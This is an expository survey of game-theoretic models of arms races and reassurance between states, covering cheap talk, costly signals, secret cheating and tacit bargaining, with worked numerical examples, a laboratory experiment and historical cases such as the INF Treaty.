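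In 1935 Britain tried much the same approach, and Germany seemed more accommodating. They signed an agreement limiting the German fleet to 35% of the size of Britain's. The British knew that they could not easily judge Hitler's strength, but thought the chance worth taking. Hitler did not intend to keep the agreement. Joseph Goebbels boasted in 1940 that Germany had hidden its goals from its enemies until it had armed. In the model's terms, Germany was one of the toughest types and sent the message "Dove" to Britain, one of the mildest.

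The paper also suggests that both sides may have been sincere doves when they agreed to the 1963 test ban treaty. Its example of a hawk is Ronald Reagan, who called the Soviet Union an evil empire and later concluded successful arms control talks with it.

These cases show that governments have used all three strategies, but they are weak evidence that the equilibrium describes real negotiations. Baliga and Sjöström assign each government to a group after seeing what it did, so almost any outcome could fit the model. The 1912 proposal also came during a naval race, while in the model governments talk before any of them has armed.

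### When talk cannot help

In *The Calculus of the Security Dilemma*, Acharya and Ramsay (2013) reach much gloomier results by changing what the governments are unsure about. In their model, the governments know each other's motives but not the exact state of military technology. They are in a prisoner's dilemma if the technology favors the attacker and a stag hunt if it favors the defender. Each side makes its own estimate of this balance, and the estimates can differ slightly.

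Acharya and Ramsay prove that both sides arm even when both estimates show a large advantage for defence. Each side may then be certain that the game is a stag hunt, that the other knows this, and that the other knows that it knows. Suppose governments hold back only when their estimate of defence's advantage reaches some cutoff. A government exactly at the cutoff thinks its rival's estimate is as likely to be below its own as above it, and any rival with a lower estimate will arm. It therefore faces at least a 50% risk that its rival arms. If restraint requires more than 50% confidence in the other side's restraint, this government will arm too. The same argument applies to any cutoff, so no government ever holds back.

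This can also be described as a rising threshold, as in the example with private costs. Suppose that attack has the advantage below zero and defence has it above zero, that the two sides' estimates differ by at most 1, and that restraint requires 60% confidence. The first step of reasoning rules out restraint for estimates below −0.8, and each further step raises the threshold by 0.2. After 55 more steps, even an estimate of 10 is too low. Acharya and Ramsay accept that no real leader reasons through so many layers of what the other side thinks, and treat the layers as a metaphor for leaders' deep suspicions about how their rivals see them.

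They then let the governments talk. They could not settle the question in general, but they found three settings in which talk changes nothing:

- In a version where the balance takes only separate, whole-number values, no exchange of messages helps.
- In two versions with continuous estimates, talk fails if only one side can speak and has a finite number of messages to choose from.
- In those two versions, it also fails if both sides can speak but each has only two messages, and restraint requires more than about 87.5% confidence.

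When only one government speaks, the problem is a government whose estimate is slightly too low for it to hold back. It plans to arm but wants its rival not to, so it sends the same reassuring message as governments that plan restraint. The rival can't tell which kind of government sent the message, so it has no reason to trust it.

In Baliga and Sjöström's model, the middle group solved this problem by volunteering that it was tough. Acharya and Ramsay explain why nobody does so in their model. When costs are private, some governments gain a lot from arming while others lose little by being exploited, so they want different things from talking. Those differences disappear when the uncertainty is about a balance of forces that affects both sides. Their result does not cover cases where restraint requires less than 50% confidence, because restraint can then survive even without talk.

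Acharya and Ramsay think that their model fits the First World War, when states disagreed about the advantage of attacking, and that models of doubt about motives fit the Second. Baliga and Sjöström, however, treat the years before 1914 as a case of doubt about motives. Both kinds of doubt were probably present, so it is unclear whether talk could have prevented the race. Baliga and Sjöström also concede that cheap talk cannot be the solution if governments fear a false alarm from a faulty warning system.

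### Provocateurs and pacifists

People other than the leaders can also talk. In *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict*, Baliga and Sjöström add an extremist in country A who knows how reluctant A's leader is to take a hard line. The extremist can only make a public statement or gesture before the two leaders decide. Everyone knows whether the extremist is a provocateur, who wants A to be aggressive and B to hold back, or a pacifist, who wants restraint from both.

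Neither leader can ignore the provocateur, even though his aims are obvious, because a provocation reveals what he knows about A's leader. If the leader is firmly peaceful or would arm anyway, a provocation would only make B more hostile, so the provocateur stays quiet. He acts when the leader is wavering and would arm only if B seemed likely to. B sees the provocation, concludes that A will arm, and prepares to do the same. A's leader expects this and arms.

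Silence also does harm. B infers from it that A's leader is not one of the waverers, most of whom would have held back if there had been no provocateur. The other types of leader A might have are worse on average, so B becomes more inclined to arm, and A in turn becomes more inclined to arm.

A provocateur can make arming much more likely. In the earlier example, with μ at 0.05 and d at 0.9, a third of governments armed. Without a provocateur, both sides refrain from arming 44% of the time. When both leaders heed the provocateur, that falls to about 5%, although a provocation occurs in only 16% of cases. Both leaders would prefer another equilibrium, in which they ignore the provocateur, but A cannot easily talk B into it because a leader who secretly planned to arm would make the same appeal. A leader who lets a provocation pass may also look weak at home.

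Baliga and Sjöström's examples include Ariel Sharon's visit to the Temple Mount in September 2000, which helped spark the Second Intifada. They also cite attacks on India in 2001 and 2008 by militants backed by Pakistan's intelligence agency, which came when Pakistan's leaders were occupied with other problems or wanted better relations with India. Schelling had mentioned the danger of a third party starting a war through an act when it was unclear who was responsible, but in this model the provocation works even when everyone knows.

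A pacifist has no comparable power to calm both sides. When each side is more inclined to arm if it expects the other to, the pacifist always wants to send the most soothing message available, so B learns nothing from the message and it has no effect. A pacifist can have influence when each side would rather back down if it expects the other to stand firm. In that case, the pacifist can use a peace rally to persuade A's leader to give way, but B also learns from the rally that toughness will work. A becomes less aggressive and B more so, and the chance of peace may go up or down.

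The provocateur's power depends on knowing the leader's mind. A provocateur who guesses wrong may make B more hostile while A's leader still holds back, which is the worst outcome for the provocateur. Baliga and Sjöström find that provocation without this knowledge is more likely to benefit the provocateur when tension is already high, since B would probably have armed anyway.

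## Reassurance through costly signals

A peaceful message from B leaves A's trust unchanged if an aggressive B would send it too. B may do better by giving something up. A costly signal is an action that reveals a state's type because another type would lose too much by imitating it. Whether the signal works depends on the imitator's loss, so it can work even if an honest state loses very little by sending it.

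Kydd modelled such signals in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) and in his book *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005). His central result is that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation.

### A small round before a large one

In Kydd's model, two states play the same game twice. The stakes differ between rounds and are usually smaller in the first. For example, the first round might concern a limit on one class of missile, while the second decides the future of the whole rivalry.

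1. Both states decide at the same moment whether to hold back or arm. All payoffs in this round are multiplied by a, so if a is 0.5, every gain and loss is half its full size.
2. Each state sees what the other did and updates its trust.
3. Both decide again, at full stakes, and the game ends.

In this example, a security seeker has the stag hunt payoffs from Yoder and Haynes given in the opening section, and an aggressive type has the prisoner's dilemma payoffs. In a single round at full stakes, a security seeker will show restraint only if its trust is at least one half, so two security seekers whose trust is 0.2 would both arm.

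If the two states play a small-stakes round first, security seekers may hold back in it while aggressive types arm. This is a separating equilibrium if neither type would gain by switching. If both states hold back, each is then certain that the other is a security seeker, and both hold back again at full stakes. If either arms, both arm in the second round.

The two types lose different amounts by holding back in the first round. An aggressive type loses *a* whatever its rival does, because it gets 1 instead of 2 against a rival that holds back and −1 instead of 0 against one that arms. A security seeker loses *a* if its rival arms but gains *a* if its rival also holds back. With trust *t*, its average loss is (1 − *t*)*a* − *ta*, or *a*(1 − 2*t*).

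Both types gain the same amount on average from holding back in the first round. With probability t, the rival is a security seeker, which will then hold back in the second round, at full stakes. In that case a security seeker gets 2 from mutual restraint, and an aggressive type gets 2 from exploiting the rival's restraint. A state that armed in the first round would get 0 in the second, so holding back adds 2t on average.

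An aggressive type therefore arms in the first round if a is at least 2t. When trust is below one half, a security seeker holds back if a(1 − 2t) is at most 2t. The signal separates the two types when

2t ≤ a ≤ 2t ÷ (1 − 2t).

If trust is 0.2, the first-round stakes, a, must lie between 0.40 and 0.67. At a = 0.5, a security seeker loses 0.3 on average by holding back and gains 0.4, so it holds back. An aggressive type would lose 0.5 for the same gain, so it arms. Two security seekers that would have armed in a single-round game now get 1 each in the first round and 2 each in the second. But a security seeker facing an aggressive rival, which it thinks 80% likely, loses 0.5 in the first round and then knows that its rival is aggressive.

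The upper limit is always above the lower one, because it equals the lower limit, 2t, divided by a number less than one. Both types lose equally if their restraint is exploited, but only the aggressive type also gives up a chance to exploit the other side. A security seeker can therefore always accept a slightly larger risk than an aggressive type can. Yoder and Haynes quote Kydd's conclusion that security seekers can cooperate "no matter how mistrustful they are to begin with".

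### First rounds that are too small or too large

If the first round is too small, aggressive types have a reason to imitate security seekers. With trust at 0.2 and a at 0.3, an aggressive type would lose 0.3 by holding back and gain 0.4. But aggressive types can't all imitate, because restraint would then reveal nothing. Trust would stay at 0.2, security seekers would arm in the second round, and aggressive types would have nothing to exploit. The result is a mixed equilibrium, in which some types choose at random between their options.

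With these numbers, there is one such equilibrium in which aggressive types hold back in the first round one time in eight. Of 100 rivals, 20 security seekers and 10 aggressive types hold back, so seeing restraint raises trust from 0.2 to two thirds. Security seekers then hold back in the second round three times out of four, which makes the rival's restraint exactly 50% likely. When both states are security seekers, both hold back at full stakes about 56% of the time. The signal has some value, but aggressive types sometimes exploit those who believe it.

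If the first round is too large, nobody takes the risk. At a = 0.8 and the same trust, a security seeker would lose 0.48 by holding back and gain only 0.4. All types arm in both rounds, so neither side learns anything. This is a pooling equilibrium, meaning that different types act alike.

States can also pool on restraint. If trust is 0.7 and a is 0.5, security seekers would hold back in the second round even without new evidence, so an aggressive type will give up 0.5 in the first round for an expected 1.4 in the second. Because everyone holds back in the first round, trust stays at 0.7, and three rivals in ten then arm at full stakes against a state that trusted them. A friendly record in minor matters is therefore weak evidence about a rival that most states already trust.

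| Trust | First-round stakes | Who holds back in the first round | Who holds back in the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/2 | Below 2t | Security seekers and some aggressive types | Security seekers, some of the time |
| Below 1/2 | From 2t to 2t/(1 − 2t) | Security seekers only | Security seekers that have met restraint |
| Below 1/2 | Above 2t/(1 − 2t) | Nobody | Nobody |
| 1/2 or more | Below 2t | Everyone | Security seekers only |
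| 1/2 or more | Above 2t | Security seekers only | Security seekers that have met restraint |

The model also always has an equilibrium in which every state arms in both rounds. Yoder and Haynes give a further reason to set it aside here: restraint in the first round also helps two trusting states coordinate on restraint in the second.

### How precise the signal has to be

Kydd's formula answers the offensive realists' "Goldilocks" objection in principle, because some stakes are always high enough to make a signal convincing but low enough that a state would still send it. The table shows how wide that range is.

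| Trust | Smallest stakes that work | Largest stakes that work |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.80 | 4.00 |
| 0.3 | 0.60 | 1.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| 0.01 | 0.0200 | 0.0204 |

At a trust of 0.05, the first step must be worth between 10% and about 11% of the full stakes. A government that estimated trust at 0.06 would choose a first step worth between 12% and 14%, which is too high for a security seeker whose trust is really 0.05. Nobody can value a missile cut that precisely against a whole rivalry. At a trust of 0.3, the workable range is much wider, and a government could be wrong by a factor of two and still succeed.

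Unequal trust makes the problem harder. If A's trust in B is 0.05 and B's trust in A is 0.2, a security-seeking A will accept stakes of at most 0.11, but an aggressive B would imitate restraint at any stakes below 0.40. Yoder and Haynes report that Kydd's substantive results still hold when trust is unequal, but with these payoffs the two sides would have to take first steps of different sizes.

The objection is therefore wrong about what is logically possible, but it is still serious between deeply hostile states, which most need reassurance. It also matters less than it seems if a signal does not have to be perfect. A mixed equilibrium can raise trust even though some aggressive types imitate the signal, as in the example above, where trust rose from 0.2 to two thirds.

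### When imitation pays more, or honesty costs more

The range never vanishes in Kydd's model, partly because Kydd assumes that an aggressive type gains no more from deceiving its rival than a security seeker gains from making peace. Yoder (2026) argues in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* that this kind of assumption makes reassurance look easier than it is. A rising power has a strong reason to behave well while it is weak, because hostile behaviour might lead others to block its rise. Once it is stronger, it can exploit them on better terms.

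Suppose that by the second round an aggressive type has grown strong enough to gain 3 from exploiting its rival, instead of 2. Its reward for early restraint is now 3t, so the first-round stakes must be at least 3t to deter it. At a trust of 0.2, the range of workable stakes shrinks from 0.40–0.67 to 0.60–0.67. If trust is below one sixth, the lower limit exceeds the upper one and no first-round stakes can separate the types. Kydd's guarantee therefore does not automatically hold when power is shifting, although Yoder and Haynes cite later models in which reassurance remains feasible. The damage must depend on how the shift works and what else the states can do.

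Yoder applies the argument to China in the early 2000s. China had shown little sign of wanting to overturn the existing order, but American observers knew that even a hostile China would have had good reason to cooperate while its economy grew. They could infer little from its cooperation, so the United States hedged. Britain had a different problem judging the rising, protectionist United States of the late nineteenth century. Because Britain was already keeping markets open at its own expense, even a country that shared its preference for open trade might have kept its own tariffs high. Britain therefore found it hard to tell whether the United States opposed the system or was only free riding on it.

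Restraint can also expose an honest state to danger from a third state. If A scraps tanks to reassure B, it has fewer to use against C. Suppose either type loses another 0.4a this way. With trust at 0.2, an aggressive type now loses 1.4a by holding back and a security seeker loses 1.0a, for the same reward of 0.4. The stakes must lie between 0.29 and 0.40, a range less than half as wide as before. Security seekers will send only smaller signals, which are easier for aggressive types to copy.

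Threats have an advantage over reassurances. A leader who publicly promises to fight for a piece of territory will look weak after backing down. Political scientists call this tying one's hands, and it puts a bluffer at risk but not a leader who means to fight. Yoder finds few equivalents for promises of restraint. Voters who distrust a rival are unlikely to punish their leader for withdrawing a concession to it, and experiments have found that audiences punish broken assurances less than broken threats, or not at all. A leader could instead promise the public a generally pacifist policy, but this would also restrict the country's dealings with hostile third parties.

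Most of the reassurance signals that scholars have proposed are therefore costly for honest states. The proposals include cutting forces, passing up easy conquests, accepting arms control and buying defensive weapons. Jervis's distinction between offensive and defensive forces offers a partial solution. If defensive weapons are recognizable and cheaper than offensive ones for defense, a security seeker pays nothing extra to buy only those. But many aggressive states would then buy only those too, so the choice would reveal only the most aggressive.

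The receiver may also misjudge what a signal is about. Kydd's game has one issue, while real states have many. A state that gives way on trade might care little about trade and a great deal about a disputed border. Yoder points out that a hostile state will want its rival to believe that it is conceding on the issue it cares about most and refusing on minor ones. A state making threats has more reason to be honest about its priorities, since it wants concessions on the issues it cares about most.

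### The model in the laboratory

Yoder and Haynes tested whether people behave as Kydd's model predicts. They collected 8,046 observations from 321 subjects in 18 sessions. Each session ran the two-round game between 24 and 43 times. For each game, a computer paired the subjects at random and made each one a security seeker or an aggressive type. Each subject learned their own type but was told only that their partner had a 1/3, 1/2 or 2/3 chance of being a security seeker.

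In the second round, a security seeker earned $1 from mutual restraint, $0.67 from arming alone, $0.33 if both armed and nothing for holding back alone. Aggressive types earned $0.67 from mutual restraint and $1 from arming alone, with the other amounts unchanged. These are the payoffs used above after adding 1 and dividing by 3, so the same formulas apply. The first-round stakes were 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1 or 2 times those of the second round. Between rounds, each subject saw what the partner had done, guessed the partner's type for a $0.50 prize, and rated their confidence in the guess.

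The 18 combinations of trust and stakes favoured cooperation. According to the model, security seekers should have held back in the first round in 17 of them. In 14, every pair of security seekers should have reached mutual restraint in the second round.

The pattern of behaviour supported Kydd. As the first-round stakes rose, aggressive players quickly stopped imitating security seekers, with the sharpest drop between 0.2 and 0.4. Security seekers held back about equally often at 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and less often at higher stakes. Restraint therefore became better evidence that a player was a security seeker. Security seekers made up less than 60% of those who held back when the stakes were 0.2, but nearly 85% when they were 2. The subjects' trust also rose more after a costlier signal. Mutual restraint in the second round was most common at intermediate stakes.

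Cooperation was far less common than predicted. Averaged over the three levels of trust, mutual restraint between security seekers peaked at just over 40%, at stakes of 0.6. With a starting trust of 1/3, conflict broke out in 60–80% of such pairs even at stakes between 0.4 and 1. Under the model, all of these pairs should have cooperated at stakes of 0.8 and 1. Lower starting trust clearly reduced cooperation, although Kydd had argued that low trust should be no obstacle.

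Some of this happened because security seekers did not take risks that were worth taking. Yoder and Haynes identified the cases in which a security seeker would have done better by holding back, given how other subjects actually behaved, and found that security seekers armed in 43.4% of them. When trust was 2/3 and stakes were 0.6, holding back in the first round was worth $0.91 on average, compared with $0.65 for arming.

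Subjects who armed when they should have held back were also worse at judging their partners. After seeing a partner hold back, their trust rose by 0.189, compared with 0.254 for subjects who had held back. They guessed the partner's type correctly 65% of the time, compared with 79% for those who had held back. Yoder and Haynes interpret this as a sign that many subjects were irrationally pessimistic, though they acknowledge that risk aversion may have contributed. Behaviour changed little with practice between the start and end of a session.

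One player's pessimism also changes what is rational for other players. If two thirds of possible partners are security seekers but only 60% of those hold back, the chance of meeting a partner who holds back is 40%, and a cautious player has good reason to arm. This may be why subjects behaved as though trust were lower than the level they had been told. In early trials with trust set at 1/3, success peaked at smaller stakes than the model predicts.

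The experiment was an easy test in one respect. At a trust of 1/3, the first round's stakes can be anywhere from 0.67 to 2 times the second round's, and the subjects knew the stakes and the starting trust exactly. No pair faced a trust of 0.05, which would narrow the range to between 0.10 and 0.11. Governments would have to find that range without being told the numbers.

### Signals that divide their audience

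In Kydd's model, all states draw the same conclusion from the same evidence. In *The Price of Peace*, Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun (2019) tested whether members of the American public do too, using two survey experiments about the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. Under the deal, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in exchange for relief from sanctions. The people who needed reassurance least were the most likely to change their beliefs after a costly signal, and the signals pushed opinion further apart.

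Suppose a dove's trust in Iran is 0.7 and a hawk's is 0.3, and both think a security-seeking Iran would be three times as likely as an aggressive one to make some concession. If Iran makes the concession, the dove's trust rises to about 0.88 and the hawk's to about 0.56, so the gap between them narrows from 0.40 to 0.31. But if the hawk thinks an aggressive Iran would have been just as likely to make it, the hawk's trust stays at 0.3 and the gap widens to 0.58.

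Kertzer and colleagues attribute the pattern to motivated scepticism, a tendency to accept information that fits one's general outlook and dismiss what does not. Polarization alone would not prove bias, because a hawk might reasonably argue that an aggressive Iran would sign to escape sanctions, and Bayes' rule would then allow little change in trust. Either way, the right size for a concession depends on how its audience will interpret it, which Kydd's formula leaves out. The people a government most needs to persuade may discount the concession most heavily.

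*Quick on the Draw* found a related bias in a survey experiment on a representative sample of the American public. Respondents took mobilizing a small part of another country's army as credible evidence of hostility, but did not see removing even a large part as conciliatory. If leaders react the same way, trust is easier to lose than to build, and a state trying to reassure them would have to make concessions large enough to endanger itself.

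Public opinion is only indirect evidence about governments, because officials have better information and more time than the public. Still, reassured leaders may need the support of legislators and voters who have not been reassured.

### Gorbachev's concessions

Kydd's main historical case is the end of the Cold War. Ronald Reagan took office in 1981 with very little trust in the Soviet Union, and many of his officials believed it had broken every arms agreement it had signed. Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in 1985 and wanted to end an expensive rivalry. By May 1988 Reagan was standing in Red Square and saying the "evil empire" belonged to another era.

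In Kydd's account, the first important costly signal was the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987, which abolished a whole class of land-based missiles. To get it, Gorbachev stopped insisting on limits to American missile defence and agreed to include the SS-23, a shorter-range Soviet missile. He then took a series of steps to disengage militarily from Europe, many without waiting for the United States to match them. A Soviet leader who still hoped to dominate Western Europe would have lost a great deal by doing all this.

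The treaty also fits the idea of intermediate stakes. It removed weapons that mattered in Europe, but the Soviet Union kept its long-range nuclear missiles and could still deter an attack on its own territory. Even if the United States had turned out to be aggressive, the loss would have been bearable.

Another reading is that the process started earlier, in Soviet domestic policy. The government released the dissident physicist Andrei Sakharov from internal exile in 1986 and began letting many more Soviet Jews emigrate. Gorbachev loosened censorship under glasnost and introduced some market forces under perestroika. American officials were already debating in April 1986 whether the Soviet Union was really changing. When Margaret Thatcher met Gorbachev in late 1987, journalists noticed that she gave the internal reforms almost as much weight as the arms talks. On this reading, the INF Treaty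 was partly a result of trust that the reforms had already created.

The order of events favours the second account of how the process began, since arms control had made little progress while trust was at its lowest. The treaty may still have mattered. A senior CIA analyst later recalled that until the autumn of 1988, sceptics could still argue that the country would drift back to its old system. That was well after both the treaty and the first reforms, so neither seems to have settled the matter alone.

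Economic strain complicates both accounts. A Soviet Union that could no longer afford the arms race might have cut its forces whatever its ambitions. If an aggressive government would have been nearly as likely to retreat as a peaceful one, the retreat was weaker evidence of good intentions than it appeared. Strain explains the release of dissidents less well, since releasing them saved no money, although a government seeking Western loans and trade might have released them too.

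### Domestic choices as signals

*The Domestic Sources of International Trust*, a 2026 article by Roseanne McManus and coauthors, turns the second reading into a general theory. According to Penn State's *McManus Publishes Article in APSR*, the article argues that domestic policies are often more useful than arms reductions for building trust between rivals, because they can help reveal a state's international intentions without exposing it to exploitation.

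In Kydd's first round, a security seeker hesitates because it benefits from restraint only if the rival reciprocates. Many domestic choices, such as freeing newspapers or selling state factories, bring a government most of their benefits and drawbacks regardless of what its rival does. McManus and coauthors call this payoff independence.

Its effect shows up clearly in the Yoder and Haynes payoffs. Suppose that a share b of the first-round payoff depends only on a state's own choice. On that share, a security seeker is always better off cooperating, as it would be if its rival had reciprocated. Its average cost of cooperating falls from a(1 − 2t) to

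a × [(1 − b)(1 − 2t) − b].

An aggressive type still loses a, since it dislikes cooperating whatever the rival does. If trust is 0.05 and b is zero, the stakes must lie between 0.10 and 0.11. Raising b to 0.25 raises the upper limit to about 0.24. If b is 0.5, a security seeker gains by cooperating and will do so at any stakes. The lower limit stays at 0.10, but there is no longer an upper one, so the stakes don't have to be set with the precision that made Kydd's signal impractical at low trust. This could explain why Gorbachev was able to begin with sweeping reforms at home when even modest arms control looked too risky.

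The weak point is the link between domestic and foreign preferences. Unlike scrapping tanks, freeing newspapers does not make an invasion harder, so it is evidence about foreign policy only to the extent that governments that free newspapers also tend to be peaceful. If an aggressive government would like the reform as much as a security seeker would, the reform does not help observers tell them apart. Which reforms reassure also depends on the observer. After a military coup in South Korea in 1961, American officials suspected its leader, Park Chung-hee, of communist sympathies, and his authoritarian government's crackdown on communists helped to reassure them.

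An imperfect domestic signal can make a military signal practical. Suppose that 90% of security seekers and 30% of aggressive types would adopt some reform. Seeing the reform raises trust from 0.10 to 0.25, which is still too low for restraint at full stakes. But the workable range for the size of a first arms control step widens from 0.20–0.25 to 0.50–1.00. The states no longer need to judge the step's size so precisely, and the step can be large enough to matter in itself.

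### Reassurance when cheating can be secret

So far, each state has been able to see what the other did in the first round. *Costly Concealment* (Yoder and Spaniel, 2022) shows that a state can credibly reassure others just by appearing to cooperate, even when it could be arming in secret. This works because hiding a violation makes it less useful. A country with a secret weapons programme, for example, might have to forgo large tests or scatter its factories.

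In the model, a sender privately knows how burdensome a violation would be for it, and chooses whether to violate and how much secrecy to use. More secrecy lowers both the chance of discovery and the gain from violating. The receiver then decides whether to accommodate the sender or contain it. Containment eliminates the sender's gain but also burdens the receiver. The formulas in Yoder and Spaniel's *Supplementary Appendix for “Costly Concealment”* allow a worked example.

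Suppose an open violation is worth 1 to the sender if the receiver does nothing, and complete secrecy reduces that to 0. The sender's private cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and containment costs the receiver 0.2. With no outside source of transparency, a violator does best with half secrecy, which halves the violation's value and keeps it hidden half the time, for an expected value of 1/4. Only senders with a private cost below 1/4 violate, which is 25 out of 100. The receiver catches about 12 or 13 of them. The rest look like the 75 honest senders, so a sender with a clean record has about a 14% chance of being a secret violator.

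That is low enough for the receiver to accommodate the sender. An honest sender gives up nothing to gain this trust, while a dishonest one can gain it only by hiding its violation, which halves the violation's value.

Transparency strengthens the effect. Suppose that satellites or a free press expose half of the violations that would otherwise stay hidden. The receiver then catches three quarters of violations instead of half. The expected value of a violation falls to 1/8, so only 12.5% of senders commit one, and a clean record leaves only about a 3% chance of a secret violation.

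Yoder and Spaniel also find that even an aggressive sender can gain from some transparency. If violations are too easy to hide and containment has little downside for the receiver, the receiver contains every sender, including those with clean records, and violators gain nothing. With a little more transparency, the receiver sometimes trusts a clean record, and violators can exploit that trust. With still more transparency, violators are worse off again because they are caught too often.

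All this depends on how much secrecy reduces the value of a violation. Suppose there were no outside transparency and complete secrecy reduced that value only from 1 to 0.5. If the receiver trusted clean records, half of all senders would violate in complete secrecy and the receiver would catch none of them, so a clean record would be no evidence of restraint.

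## Tacit bargaining: reciprocal restraint without a treaty

A costly signal works by changing what a rival believes about a state's motives. But two states can also restrain each other while each believes the other is hostile, if each holds back only as long as the other does. Political scientists call it tacit bargaining when states reach such an arrangement through moves and countermoves, without a formal agreement.

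Schelling's *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization* (1960, reprinted 2005) uses a pause in nuclear testing as its main example. The United States and the Soviet Union had both stopped testing in late 1958, without a signed document or inspection rights. Schelling thought each side abstained partly because it expected the other to resume if it did, and pointed out that a signed agreement would rest mainly on the same expectation. American bombers also stayed behind lines that the Soviets could presumably recognize, and neither side jammed the other's military communications. In *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), Schelling and Morton Halperin defined arms control broadly enough to include such informal restraint.

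Without a written agreement, each side has to infer the terms from the other's conduct. Schelling concluded that tacit limits must be simple and usually all-or-none. Anyone can understand a halt to all nuclear tests. If each side instead chose which yields and altitudes to stop testing, they would probably choose differently, and neither could be sure the other had given up as much. Motives are also hard to infer. The United States might shift to missile submarines because they are poor weapons for a surprise attack, but Soviet leaders might see only an increase in missiles.

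### Rules for answering a rival's moves

Downs, Rocke and Siverson (1985), in *Arms Races and Cooperation*, compared tacit bargaining with negotiation and unilateral action. They considered four sources of uncertainty: bluffing, poor intelligence, misinterpretation, and weak control over one's own side. George Downs and David Rocke then simulated the process in *Tacit Bargaining and Arms Control* (1987). In the simulation, the cost of adding arms rises with the square of the increase, so each state has a rate of building that suits it best whatever its rival does. Both start at that rate. One then makes a cooperative gesture by building less, and the other responds by one of several rules:

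- A strict reciprocator copies the other side's last change.
- A cautious reciprocator answers a gesture with a smaller one.
- A rival in "Deadlock" carries on building as before.

Suppose both sides have been adding 10 missiles a year, and A drops to 4 and stays there. A strict reciprocator drops to 4 the following year. A cautious one closes half the remaining gap each year, dropping to 7, then 5.5, then 4.75. A ends up 6 missiles behind the strict reciprocator and almost 12 behind the cautious one. If the rival is in Deadlock, A falls another 6 missiles behind every year.

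A state doesn't know which strategy its rival is using. Downs and Rocke therefore scored seven strategies against three possible rival strategies, and mapped which of the seven did best for each combination of probabilities the state might assign to those three. No single strategy is best for every state, because the best choice depends on what a state already believes about its rival.

They also gave the states a biased view of each other's moves, and noted that a larger bias made tacit bargaining almost impossible. Suppose, for example, that each side exactly copies the increases it sees, but sees them as 10% larger than they are. If one side adds 4 missiles, the other adds 4.4, the first then adds 4.8, and after ten moves both are back to adding about 10. With a bias of 50%, this takes three moves.

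### How long to punish

A state can also answer an apparent violation by arming for a fixed period and then returning to restraint. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Game Theory with Engineering Applications* describes a closely related economics problem from Green and Porter (1984), in which firms see a low market price and can't tell whether a competitor overproduced or demand was weak.

In the prisoner's dilemma from the opening section, each side gets 1 if both hold back and 0 if both arm. If only one arms, it gets 2 and the other gets −1. Suppose each round has a 90% chance of leading to another, so the rivalry lasts ten rounds on average. Each side always notices real arming, but in one round out of ten, somebody mistakes restraint for arming. Both sides know when this has happened, and both arm for a fixed number of rounds before holding back again.

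If the spell lasts T rounds and the chance of a false alarm is e, the expected total from holding back is

V = 1 ÷ (1 − 0.9(1 − e) − e × 0.9^(T+1)).

A side that cheats once gets 2, waits out the spell, and returns to restraint, for a total of 2 + 0.9^(T+1) × V.

| Length of spell | Total from holding back | Total from cheating once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 round | 9.2 | 9.4 |
| 2 rounds | 8.5 | 8.2 |
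| 5 rounds | 7.3 | 5.9 |
| 10 rounds | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| Forever | 5.3 | 2.0 |

With no errors, restraint would be worth 10. A one-round spell of arming after an alarm is too short to deter cheating, because a cheater gains more than it loses. Two rounds are enough, and a longer spell gives up cooperation unnecessarily. Nobody cheats in this equilibrium, so both sides can work out that every alarm is false. They still have to arm, because a state known to forgive alarms would give its rival a reason to cheat.

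The calendar length of a round depends on how fast a state can respond. Downs and colleagues suggest modeling the rivalry as one game per week if a state can respond after a week. Slow detection lengthens the round and gives a cheater more time to benefit. The same problem arises in AI races when detection lags.

### How deep restraint can go

Because costs in Downs and Rocke's simulation rise with the square of the increase, a state loses little by building slightly less than it would like, and much more by building far less. To give the worked game the same feature, let k be the depth of restraint, from 0 for none to 1 for full. Each side gains 2k from its rival's restraint and loses k² from its own. At k = 1, the payoffs are the same as those used above. Halving the depth from 1 to 0.5 keeps three quarters of the net benefit of mutual restraint but cuts the gain from cheating to a quarter.

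| Rounds with a false alarm | Shortest spell that protects full restraint | Total from full restraint | Deepest restraint that a one-round spell protects | Total from that restraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 rounds | 10.0 | 95% | 10.0 |
| 10% | 2 rounds | 8.5 | 85% | 9.0 |
| 20% | 2 rounds | 7.5 | 76% | 8.0 |
| 30% | 4 rounds | 5.2 | 66% | 7.0 |
| 40% | 8 rounds | 3.3 | 57% | 6.0 |
| 50% | None works | 0 | 47% | 5.0 |

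Noise reduces the value of full restraint by setting off more spells and making each one longer. Once false alarms occur in more than about 44% of rounds, even the threat to arm forever can't sustain full restraint. Shallower restraint can still be sustained, and it is worth more than full restraint at every level of noise in the table. In a 1996 article with Peter Barsoom, Downs and Rocke argued similarly that deeper cooperation under treaties needs stronger enforcement because it gives each side more to gain by cheating. Even after signing a treaty, each side still needs to respond when the other seems to be cheating, which helps explain why Downs and Rocke's *Tacit Bargaining, Arms Races, and Arms Control* (1990) presents tacit bargaining as especially relevant to maintaining treaties.

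The right-hand columns are probably too optimistic. They assume that a side would notice a breach of a shallow limit as reliably as a breach of a deep one, but a small overrun is much easier to miss, or to suspect when none has happened. Schelling's advice about simple limits helps here. Rivals who can't see each other well may do better to give up one minor activity completely than to cut a major one by a third.

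### When only one side knows about the mistake

In the worked game, both sides know when an alarm has gone off. Acemoglu and Wolitzky show that this assumption matters a lot. In their repeated security dilemma, two states take turns moving first, and the second mover sometimes mistakes restraint for arming. The states care only about the current round, so threats play no part and restraint depends on trust.

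Two security seekers eventually settle into peace if both can see when one has misread the other. A state whose restraint has been misread understands why its rival has turned hostile, and keeps holding back until the rival reads it correctly.

If the misreading is private, one mistake can permanently end cooperation. Suppose the payoffs are as in the first section's stag hunt, both sides start with a trust of 0.7, and the second mover misreads one act of restraint in ten. A holds back in the first round and B misreads it. B's trust falls to 0.19, so B arms when its turn comes to move first. A can't tell whether B is aggressive, B misread A, or A is now misreading B. A's trust falls to 0.31, below the 0.37 it needs to risk holding back first. A then arms, as B expected, and neither side ever tries restraint again.

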